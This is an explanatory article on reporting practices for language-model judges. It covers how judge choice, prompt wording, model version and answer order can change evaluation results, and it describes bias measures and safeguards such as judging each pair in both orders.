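# Reporting practices that reveal when a result depends on a language-model judge

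## What it means for a conclusion to depend on the judge

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to score, label or rank the outputs of an AI system, such as a chatbot, a summariser or a coding agent. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the material to evaluate, C is the context added to it (usually a prompt template), P is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation, which may be a number, a choice or a label. E depends on P and C as well as on x, so changing the judge model or its prompt can change a score even when the outputs stay the same.

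Judges work in two main formats. In direct scoring, the judge rates one answer alone, often on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, or with a yes or no. In pairwise comparison, it receives a question with two answers and picks the better answer or declares a tie. Researchers then combine the verdicts into a win rate, or a ranking if they have many systems. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the method, describes a drawback of each format. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 10 systems make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Direct scoring avoids this growth, but its scores can miss small differences and are likely to fluctuate more when the judge model changes.

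Researchers adopted language-model judges because the alternatives were slow or crude. Human raters cost money and take days or weeks. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text, which is of little use when a question has many good answers with few words in common. A program that can mark a multiple-choice test cannot grade a travel article, but a language model can do so in seconds. Thousands of papers on the method had appeared by 2025. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, reviewed the reasons researchers commonly give for using judges and found four underlying assumptions: that judges can stand in for human judgment, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap. The last two, even if true, have no bearing on whether the verdicts are right.

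### Judge-dependent conclusions

A conclusion is judge-dependent if it changes when the judge model, its prompt or the order of the answers changes. Suppose a team compares systems A and B on 100 questions and allows no ties. Under judge J, A beats B on 56 questions. Under judge K, with the same questions and answers, A beats B on only 47. If the team publishes only the figure from judge J and concludes that A is better, readers can't tell that judge K would have reversed the conclusion.

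At least nine verdicts must differ between the two judges for A's total to fall from 56 to 47. The true number may be much larger, since 25 questions could move from A to B while 16 move from B to A. The conclusion depends on the judge because 56 and 47 lie on opposite sides of 50. If judge K had given A 53 wins, the win rate would have changed, but the claim "A is better" would have survived. The claim could still be true, because judge J may be the better judge. When a score changes after the judge is replaced, the new judge may be more capable, biased in another direction, or weak on a different part of the dataset, or the software may have extracted its verdicts differently. The score alone is not enough to separate these explanations, a problem that Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call evaluator-replacement ambiguity in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

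*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports a real case much like the invented one. GPT-4.1 judged fixed answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, to 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, under eight versions of the instructions. On a scale where 50 means parity, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 53.45 under the default instructions and 49.36 under a version that asked for the verdict without any reasoning and also dropped several other instructions. A reader would conclude from the first score that GPT-4.1 mini was slightly ahead, but from the second that the models were level. Most of the change came from ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts, so the shorter instructions seldom made the judge swap winners.

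Many conclusions hold up when the judge changes. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models discover hypotheses, re-ran its whole evaluation with a second judge on the same submissions and obtained essentially the same leaderboard. Each study therefore needs to test for dependence on the judge rather than presume it.

### Biases that produce dependence

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of the answers for judges from four families of openly released models and found that 55.4% of the verdict pairs reversed. A judge choosing at random would reverse about half of its verdicts, so a rate above 50% suggests that position is a cause.

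Preference for length, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers regardless of quality, and it varies considerably between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on pairs in which one answer had been expanded. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, a clear preference for longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a mild preference for shorter ones. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no correlation between length and verdict in 21 judges, but they used a different measure and a single set of instructions, and they warn against generalising from this result.

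Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of models from the same developer. It is hard to measure because a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. To separate the two, Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same answering models, and still found that judges from all four families favoured models from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) add that a judge may err because it cannot answer the question correctly itself, and that some of these errors look like self-preference.

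### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if its repeated measurements agree, and valid if it measures what the researchers claim to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues treat random error, which makes repeated measurements disagree, as a problem of reliability, and systematic error, which pushes all measurements the same way, as a problem of validity. Averaging over many questions reduces random error but not systematic error.

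The usual check on reliability is to run the same judge on the same items again. Yorke did this at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. Three unchanged runs of the default instructions gave total scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50. Between any two of those runs, the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts on average. The changes went in both directions in similar numbers and mostly cancelled in the total. This is acceptable for comparing the two models, but it probably makes the individual verdicts too unreliable to use as training labels. The remaining differences in the total can also change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. The same three runs put GPT-4.1 mini in 11th, 7th and 11th place among 28 models.

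A judge can be highly reliable without being valid. Norman and colleagues measured a test-retest reliability of 0.992 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, the highest of the judges they tested for consistency. But the model repeated the same error nearly every time. It had the worst position bias of all 21 judges, with the first-listed answer's share of wins 19 points away from an even split.

A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and change its verdict when an edit alters that quality. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that most research on judges has tested only the first requirement. They tried both kinds of edit on scientific claims, using seven judges to detect claims that went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdicts under 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed them under only 31.9%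 of the edits that altered the claim's scope or strength.

Validity can also fail because the judge's prompt specifies the wrong thing to measure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this problem in a system of cooperating agents. The researchers wanted to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the scoring counted any statement incompatible with the facts, so it penalized agents for reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the error when scored in the same way, so a better judge would not have helped.

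### Cohen's kappa and Kendall's tau

The simplest measure of how well a judge matches a human is the share of items on which they agree. Its weakness is that two raters will agree on some items by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a judge and a human each accept half of a set of answers and reject the rest, and they agree on 70% of them. Chance would give 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

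Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. If judge and human each accept 90% of the answers, chance alone produces 82% agreement, so 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.17. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement with humans on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of that gap, since at their stated chance rate of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw figure also leaves out the items that humans called ties, which are likely to be the hard ones.

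Researchers also use kappa to measure how well two judges agree, or how well one judge agrees with itself across repeated runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) warns that low agreement of either kind can undermine a benchmark even when the other kind is high. In Yorke's data, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.763 between unchanged runs of GPT-4.1 and 0.435 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 0.435 should be compared with 0.763 rather than with perfect agreement, because two judges can't be expected to agree perfectly when one of them does not fully agree with itself.

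Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, whereas kappa measures agreement on single items. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges rank nine systems (36 pairs) and compared the results with a ranking from human votes. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a tau of 0.89, with 34 pairs in the voters' order and two reversed. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.17, with 21 pairs in the voters' order and 15 reversed.

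The two measures can differ sharply. Haiku's ranking was close to the human one, but its kappa with the individual votes was only 0.27. Some of that disagreement is noise in the votes, because only one user voted on each comparison, and such noise largely averages out in a ranking. A high tau therefore supports a paper's leaderboard but gives little evidence about whether to trust the judge on a particular answer.

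### Safeguards

Researchers have proposed five main safeguards against conclusions that depend on the judge. Four are tests that the authors run themselves. The fifth, naming the judge and publishing its prompt, only lets other people test for dependence. The calibration set in the table is a group of items that both humans and the judge have labelled. Researchers use it to estimate how often the judge errs.

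| Safeguard | Failure it can expose | Failure it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the judge and publishing its prompt | A prompt that asks a different question from the one in the paper's claim; a judge from the same developer as one of the systems | Whether the result would change under another judge or prompt, until somebody runs the test |
| Judging in both answer orders | Position bias | Preference for length and self-preference, which stay the same when the answers trade places |
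| Repeating the comparison with a judge from another developer | A result that rests on one judge's habits, including self-preference | Errors that both judges share |
| Calibrating on human labels | Systematic differences between the judge and human raters | Mistakes in the human labels, and errors on kinds of items missing from the calibration set |
| Stating uncertainty | A lead too small for the number of questions | A bias that pushes every batch of questions the same way |

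The invented comparison of systems A and B illustrates the last row. With 100 questions, a score of 56 wins has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46 to 66. That range includes 50, so readers who saw it reported would know that A's lead might be luck. If the team then collects 2,000 questions and A again wins 56% under judge J, the interval narrows to about 54% to 58%, and the lead looks secure. Judge K could still give A 47% on the same 2,000 questions, because the interval accounts for chance in which questions the team drew but not for the choice of judge.

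## Naming the judge model and publishing its prompt

To reproduce a judge's score, researchers need the model and the prompt as well as the answers it scored. A sentence such as "we used GPT-4o to rate helpfulness from 1 to 5" doesn't specify which version of GPT-4o was used, what instructions it had, what a 3 meant, or how the judge's replies were handled when they contained no number.

### What a reader needs to rerun a judge

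| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | The full identifier, such as claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219, or for a downloaded model the hash that fixes the exact version of its files |
| Access | The dates of the calls, the service or program that made them, and any system prompt which that program adds |
| Decoding settings | Temperature and other sampling settings, length limit, reasoning effort, number of runs |
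| Prompt and rubric | The verbatim text, including worked examples and the required answer format |
| Rating scale | The range, the meaning of its points, and whether the judge may use decimals |
| Extraction | How the software reads a verdict out of the judge's reply |
| Exceptions | The rules for ties, refusals and unreadable replies, and how many of each occurred |
| Aggregation | How single verdicts become the published figure: an average, a majority vote, a win rate or a cut-off |

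The rule for unreadable replies can decide which system wins a comparison. Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on 100 questions and gives 48 wins to A and 42 to B, and the software can't read the judge's other 10 replies. If the researchers drop those 10, A wins 53% of the rest. If the software counts them as wins for A, A wins 58%. If it counts them as wins for B, A wins only 48% and loses the comparison.

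Yang and colleagues had two judges debate each comparison for up to three rounds. Pairing a very small judge with a strong one appeared to raise accuracy by about 30 percentage points. But their software had recorded a win for answer A whenever it could not parse a first-round reply, and they had not kept the replies. They therefore could not separate the effect of the debate from that of the fallback rule, and they present the gain as only suggestive.

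Some papers have better rules for handling unreadable judge replies. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives these replies a random label and keeps them in the total, which favours neither side but pulls the result towards chance. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a range for the one judge that produced such replies, from the figure for readable replies alone to the figure under the worst assumption about the rest. The range is more useful because it shows readers whether the unreadable replies could have changed the conclusion.

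To extract a verdict, some researchers let the judge write a reply and search it for the answer. Others save computation by looking only at the first token (a word or part of a word) the model would produce. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) found that this token was not a verdict on up to 49% of pairs. Changing two characters of the answer format moved the share of usable first tokens by 17 percentage points, so a paraphrase of the prompt can't replace its exact text.

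### Why a product name is not enough

A provider can replace the model behind a product name, and an alias in its API may point to one version in March and another in June. Even when the version number is visible, a small change in it can matter a lot.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured this with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep, so they knew which version did the judging. In each of three model families, an older and a newer version scored the same machine-learning research proposals under the same instructions. Mistral-Small 3.2 is the same size as version 3.1, but it gave a single score to 93% of 300 proposals. Of the proposals that version 3.1 had placed in the top 30%, 59% dropped out under version 3.2, compared with about 70% if the new selection had been random.

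Mistral-Small 3.2's scores collapsed on proposals but not on code reviews. Reading its explanations would not have exposed the fault, because it still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, its lists still differed between sound and flawed proposals. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in its proposal scores but had no effect on version 3.1. A reader who has the prompt but not the model version can't tell which of these judges produced a result.

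Newer judges aren't always stricter, so readers can't correct for a new version by assuming that they are. The newer Qwen judge was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than its predecessor. The newer Gemma judge was stricter on a small test set that Zhang and Yang built for the purpose, but on the wider pool of proposals the difference was too small to show which way it went.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires the exact model version, the configuration and the date of the study to appear in the paper itself. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found the exact version in only 16.4% of the papers it analysed, although more than 80% of its survey respondents considered reporting it essential.

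Even with an exact identifier, readers have to trust the provider. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) points out that a recorded identifier does not prove which weights a remote service ran, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) notes that some commercial services reveal little about their versions. The main reason to report access dates is that if a provider later admits to a change, readers can at least tell whether a study came before or after it.

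### Two Claude versions under one frozen prompt

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate 3,563 peer reviews of machine-learning papers. The judge read each review without the paper it assessed. It labelled the review as mainly impressionistic, mainly analytical, mixed or non-evaluative, and scored the quality of its reasoning from 1 to 5. To check whether these ratings were stable, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate 100 of the reviews twice and GPT-4o rate them once, all with the same frozen prompt.

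The two runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same label to 84% of the reviews (kappa 0.77). Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with GPT-4o, a rival developer's model, on 71% (kappa 0.58), but with its own successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on only 33% (kappa 0.14). The disagreement arose partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often labelled short reviews as non-evaluative.

The researchers dropped replies with broken formatting, which left 76 to 85 of the 100 reviews in each comparison. The missing reviews can't explain the gap between versions. Even if the two versions had agreed on every missing review and the two runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had disagreed on every one, agreement would have been only 43% between the versions and still 64% between the runs.

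Chen and colleagues report no repeat run of Sonnet 4.6, so some of the disagreement between versions may come from variation in that model's ratings from one run to the next. The reassuring kappa of 0.77 is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the ratings behind the study's main findings came from Sonnet 4.6. The researchers acknowledge that some of their headline numbers on AI-written and human reviews are specific to the model version.

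In the same study, an earlier stability check gave a kappa of 0.09, which would suggest that the judge had almost no consistency. The researchers traced that figure to revisions of the prompt, which meant the check had compared verdicts made under different instructions. Saving the prompt with each batch of verdicts makes this kind of mistake easy to find.

### Prompt, scale and model compared

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested which of these choices matters most by combining ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales into 120 judges. Each judge rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentiment sentence, and fifteen had rated each toxicity sentence. The researchers converted all scores to a scale of 1 to 7 and measured how far each judge's average was from the human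 average.

The table shows how much that distance changes when one choice varies and the others stay fixed. The average change comes first, followed by the most extreme change in brackets.

| Choice varied | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.06 (0.24) | 0.19 (0.93) | 0.07 (0.29) |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 (0.26) | 0.15 (0.71) | 0.13 (0.44) |
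| Judge model | 0.08 (0.39) | 0.15 (0.53) | 0.15 (0.53) |

The rating scale had the largest effect on toxicity scores, while the judge model had the largest effect on sentiment scores. Most of the scale's effect came from one of the four scales tested, which ran from −3 to 3. Judges rated toxicity too high on it, probably because they treated 0 as the natural score for a neutral sentence, when a harmless sentence should score −3. Longer prompts that explained each point of the scale reduced the error. Without that scale, the judge model has the largest effect on toxicity scores too, which fits Vaugrante and Hagendorff's general conclusion that the model is the main source of variation.

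Most of the shifts were small. Across all 240 combinations of judge and task, the average distance from the human ratings was 0.11 points, and any of these choices is unlikely to overturn a large reported difference in sentiment. The ranking of the judges was much less stable. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with humans on toxicity under four combinations of prompt and scale, but came ninth out of ten under two others. A judge that performs best in a test with one prompt may only be the best match for that prompt.

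In a second task, the judges were given reference answers and marked answers to 600 very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect. The researchers varied reasoning effort instead of the scale, which made 60 judges. Each judge was right on between 92.7% and 98.3% of the answers, and reasoning effort made almost no difference. The kind of mistake varied with the prompt and the model. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of the errors under the shortest prompt and 52.4% under the longest. The difference between models was larger, with 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

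These percentages refer only to the errors, so the effect on a published score is smaller than they suggest. Given the number of errors, the short prompt would overstate the answering model's accuracy by about 2 percentage points and the long prompt by about 0.2. Gemini 3.7 Flash would overstate it by 5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Terra would understate it by 0.8. These two judges are each around 95% accurate, but their scores for the same answers would differ by more than 6 points. Within one study, much of this may cancel because the same judge grades every system, but a reader who compares figures from two papers needs to know which judge each paper used.

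A judge's leniency would not cancel out in a comparison between systems if the judge favoured one of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that self-preference may have contributed to Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency as a judge. The accuracy figures should also be read with some caution, because the researchers took the correct label for most items from the consensus of the judges they were testing.

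### Twenty models reviewing the same submissions

Judge models used for peer review often have to apply a cut-off as well as give a score, and a change of version can then do much more damage. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review 24 submissions to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference, before the conference had made its decisions. Each model filled in the official review form and rated each paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as an acceptance.

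Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, accepted 82% of the papers. The next versions accepted 46% (Opus 4.7), 54% (Opus 4.8), 17% (Opus 5) and 12% (Opus 5.5, from September). Human reviewers gave an accepting rating in 31% of their reviews of the same papers. The acceptance rate for Google's models fell from 79% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, two models that Guo treats as one product line. OpenAI's models all accepted between 0% and 29%, so a new version does not always change the rate much.

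The main sample had only 24 papers, but the result held on larger samples. In a test that Guo registered in advance, Opus 4.6 accepted 62% of 183 randomly drawn submissions and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. Ninety-five papers moved from acceptance to rejection, and none moved the other way. Between the two Gemini models, acceptance fell from 68% to 15% on 60 random submissions. Repeating a review with the same model version changed the verdict on at most 5 of the 24 papers in the main sample.

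Guo then checked whether the instructions were responsible. The original prompt included a warning that most submissions are not accepted. When Guo removed that warning, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. When Guo instead stated that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked for ratings to match, they accepted 92% and 12%, so the two versions still differed widely even with an explicit target.

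The client, the program through which the judge runs, can also affect its ratings. Guo had used Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool, which adds its own system prompt. Replacing that system prompt with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate from 82% to 57% but did not change any of Opus 5.5's ratings. A paper that printed the full review prompt without naming the client would therefore have omitted a setting that affected Opus 4.6's results.

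The versions agreed more on how the papers ranked than on which to accept. Guo also asked each model to estimate a paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 further papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, while their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. Two runs of the same version correlated at about 0.9 on the main sample, so changing the version did reorder some papers. If each version accepts its own top 30%, the two agree on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they use their raw ratings. A claim that one set of papers is better than another therefore has a fair chance of holding under a different Opus version, unlike a claim that a given share of papers deserves acceptance. Rankings may be less stable in other product lines, since two versions of OpenAI's small Luna model had a rank correlation of only 0.10.

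The written critiques accounted for part of the change. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from the Opus reviews of 79 papers and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate the remaining text. GPT-6.1 Sol accepted more than a third of the papers when given the Opus 4.6 critiques, and 1% when given the Opus 5.5 critiques. Much of this gap, 24 points, remained after a rewrite that removed evaluative wording and kept the technical points. The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6. To understand why two versions disagree, readers need the judge's full replies as well as its scores.

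None of this shows which version is the better reviewer. Guo has registered tests of how well the models predict the conference's decisions, with results due after 16 December 2026.

### When the provider withdraws the judge

Disclosure cannot guarantee replication, because providers retire closed models, and after that nobody outside the company can rerun the judge. It can still help explain why results differ. In the study by Chen and colleagues, two Claude versions disagreed while both were still available, and without exact identifiers nobody could have discovered that the version was the cause. Readers can also check a published prompt against the paper's claim without access to the model.

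One reply to the objection is to archive the verdicts. Zhang and Yang released all 14,882 of their judge calls. The files for *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* contain the raw verdicts and rationales, a record of which replies the software failed to read, the prompts, and the dates of the calls. With such an archive, other researchers can recount the wins, apply a different rule to ties or unreadable replies, and compare a new judge with the old one item by item. Yang and colleagues could have salvaged their debate experiment if they had kept their raw replies. But a later team can't add a new system to the comparison, because the archive contains no verdicts on it.

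An archived verdict may also come from a judge that would sometimes answer differently if run again. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that its GPT-5 judges ran at a fixed temperature of 1 and that Claude's temperature could not be set, so neither could run at zero. Saving several runs per item would at least record how much the verdicts vary.

Researchers can also run an open-weight judge alongside the closed one, and Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, ask users of proprietary judges whether they offer such an alternative. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* goes further and bases its central claims on four open-weight judges. Anyone who saves the files can apply these judges to new systems for as long as suitable hardware exists. Researchers who use an open model through a hosting service have less assurance, because they must still trust that the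 service ran the version it named. If the open and closed judges disagree, later teams can replicate only the open judge's result and must rely on the archive for the closed judge's.

Chen and colleagues propose that claims about a judge's reliability should name the model they apply to. Findings can be worded the same way. "Sonnet 4.6, with this prompt, scored the AI-written reviews higher than the human ones" remains true after Anthropic withdraws Sonnet 4.6. One judge's scores don't establish the broader claim that "the AI-written reviews were better." The drawback of the narrower wording is that few readers care about Sonnet 4.6's scores for their own sake. Authors who want to make the broader claim have to test it with other judges.

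## Judging each pair of answers in both orders

Readers can't tell from a published pairwise prompt template which system's answer went into which slot. The order can determine which system wins, so the usual safeguard is to run every comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. This became standard advice through MT-Bench, the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues.

### The MT-Bench study

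MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, a model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Language-model judges compared every pair of models, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes.

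The researchers measured position bias on pairs of answers meant to be nearly equal in quality. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice and showed both answers to three judges in both orders. The prompt told the judges not to let the order influence them. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75.0% of the pairs, partly because of the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%.

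The test was hard because even people could not always tell the two answers apart. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, and for 98.8% of those between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B. By subject, the rate was 86% for mathematics and coding but only 36% for the humanities.

Zheng and colleagues proposed two remedies. The conservative one is to have the judge compare the answers in both orders and count a win only if it prefers the same answer each time. Conflicting verdicts count as a tie. The other remedy is to choose the order at random for each question and rely on the effect of order to cancel out over many questions. They used the conservative rule in their own experiments, and the handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends it.

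### What "over 80% agreement" meant

The study is best known for finding that GPT-4 agrees with human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agree with each other. Later papers have cited this finding to justify using language-model judges. For example, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) summarises the study as showing that strong judges closely match human preferences, with over 80% agreement.

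The exact figure was 85%, compared with 81% between two humans, but it covers only cases in which both GPT-4 and the human picked a winner. The researchers left out ties, including every comparison on which GPT-4 contradicted itself after the swap. That left 859 of 1,343 votes on the opening questions. When they kept all the votes and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between two humans. GPT-4 still agreed with humans about as often as a second human did, but 66% is much less reassuring than 85%.

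Leaving out the inconsistent verdicts also makes weak judges look almost as good as strong ones. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots, agreement with humans was 87% for GPT-4, 84% for Claude-v1 and 83% for GPT-3.5. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%.

The 85% is also an average over strong and weak models. Even among clear verdicts, agreement fell to about 70% for the most closely matched pairs of models. Agreement is likely to be closer to 70% when a paper compares two systems of similar quality.

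### Order alone can reverse a comparison

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) appeared a month before the MT-Bench paper and showed how much a fixed order can distort a comparison. Wang, Li and colleagues compared the open model Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT and with Alpaca-13B on 80 questions. The judge saw both answers in one prompt and scored each from 1 to 10.

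| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna wins when shown first | Vicuna wins when shown second | Verdicts that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |

With ChatGPT as the judge, a researcher using the same answers and the same prompt could have reported that Vicuna lost badly to ChatGPT or that it won easily, depending on which answer came first. Verdicts can also change without changing the total. In the bottom row, four of GPT-4's 80 verdicts differed between the two orders, yet Vicuna's win rate was identical.

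Wang and colleagues proposed averaging each answer's scores over the two orders, instead of declaring a tie when the verdicts conflict. Suppose answer A beats answer B 9 to 5 in one order and loses 7 to 8 in the other. A wins on average, 8 to 6.5, whereas the MT-Bench rule gives a tie. Averaging accounts for the size of each margin, but assumes that the judge's scores measure margins properly.

They checked the method against the majority verdict of three of the authors. With six judgments per question, GPT-4 matched that verdict on 60.9% of questions when all six used one randomly chosen order, and on 62.5% when three used each order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. These gains are between one and three questions out of 80. The original method matched the verdict on 52.7% of questions with GPT-4, and most of the improvement over it came from having the judge write an explanation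 before scoring and from sampling several judgments. Using both orders prevents a systematic advantage for one system, but this experiment gives only weak evidence that it makes individual verdicts more accurate than the same number of calls in one randomly chosen order.

Conflicting judgments also help in choosing which questions people should review. Wang and colleagues sent people the 20% of questions (16 of 80) on which GPT-4's six judgments were most divided, and accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. Those 16 questions became correct automatically because the human majority was also the answer key. But the size of the rise implies that GPT-4 had been wrong on about 9 of the 16, compared with 30 of all 80.

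### A worked example

Suppose systems A and B are equally good and both answer the same 100 questions. On 80 of them, the judge chooses based on the quality of the answers, and each system wins 40. On the other 20, the judge picks whichever answer comes first.

| Order of the answers | A wins | B wins | Inconsistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 60 | 40 | Unknown |
| Random for each question | About 50 | About 50 | Unknown |
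| Both orders | 40 | 40 | 20 |

If A always comes first, it wins all 20 of the arbitrary verdicts and appears clearly better. A random order splits them roughly equally, so the total is about right, but it doesn't show that a fifth of the verdicts had nothing to do with the answers. Researchers who recorded the positions could notice that the first answer won about 60 times, but they couldn't tell which questions were affected. Judging each pair in both orders identifies all 20 of those questions.

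Papers should report the inconsistency rate as well as the corrected win rate, because the corrected win rate alone does not show how often the judge's verdict depended on the order of the answers. Suppose a judge picked the first answer in both orders on 90 questions and decided the other 10 on the merits, giving 5 wins to each system. The win rate among consistent verdicts would again be 50%, but the inconsistency rate would be 90%, compared with 20% in the first case.

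Some verdicts that change when the answers are swapped would have changed anyway. When Yorke ran GPT-4.1 repeatedly with the same prompt and order, more than a fifth of the verdicts changed. Running one order twice gives a baseline, and only the excess over that baseline is evidence of position bias. Papers also use different names for the inconsistency rate, including conflict rate, swap error and flip rate. Readers need to check the definitions, because in *The Coin Flip Judge?* "flip rate" instead measures how much a judge's verdicts vary over repeated trials.

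### How often current judges change their verdicts

Most newer judges change their verdicts less often than the judges of 2023 when the order of the answers is reversed, but they still change some. On research ideas, *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports changed verdicts in at most 11.0% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which also compares research proposals, found rates of 7.5% to 29.4% for ten judges and 55.0% for the older GPT-4o. Rates were higher in *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight judges compared chatbot answers that contained advertising. They changed 31.4% of their verdicts on average, and the most consistent judge changed 24.4%. Small models can be much less consistent; Llama 3 8B changed 76.2% of its verdicts in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025).

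Judges also differ in which position they favour. Those in the MT-Bench study mostly preferred the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite when Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in both orders. Of 908 pairs on which order affected its verdict, it chose whichever summary came second on 794 and whichever came first on one. Researchers therefore can't correct for position by assuming that the first answer has an advantage.

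*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) objects that inconsistency rates are a poor guide to a judge's quality, because most inconsistent verdicts come from pairs of nearly equal answers and those comparisons often matter least for ranking systems correctly. The MT-Bench results support the first point, since a judge that looked unreliable when comparing two GPT-3.5 answers was almost perfectly consistent when comparing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B. Inconsistency rates from papers with different answer pairs are therefore not comparable. But when a paper's main claim is that a new system narrowly beats its closest rival, the claim depends on the difficult pairs, so the inconsistency rate on those pairs matters a great deal.

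### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The June 2026 study by Norman and colleagues measured agreement, consistency and bias in the same judges. It covered 21 models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments, made in March and April 2026 at temperature zero. The judges worked on three sets of answer pairs:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons labelled by human experts according to preference
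- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs in fields such as mathematics and coding, labelled by objective correctness
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer

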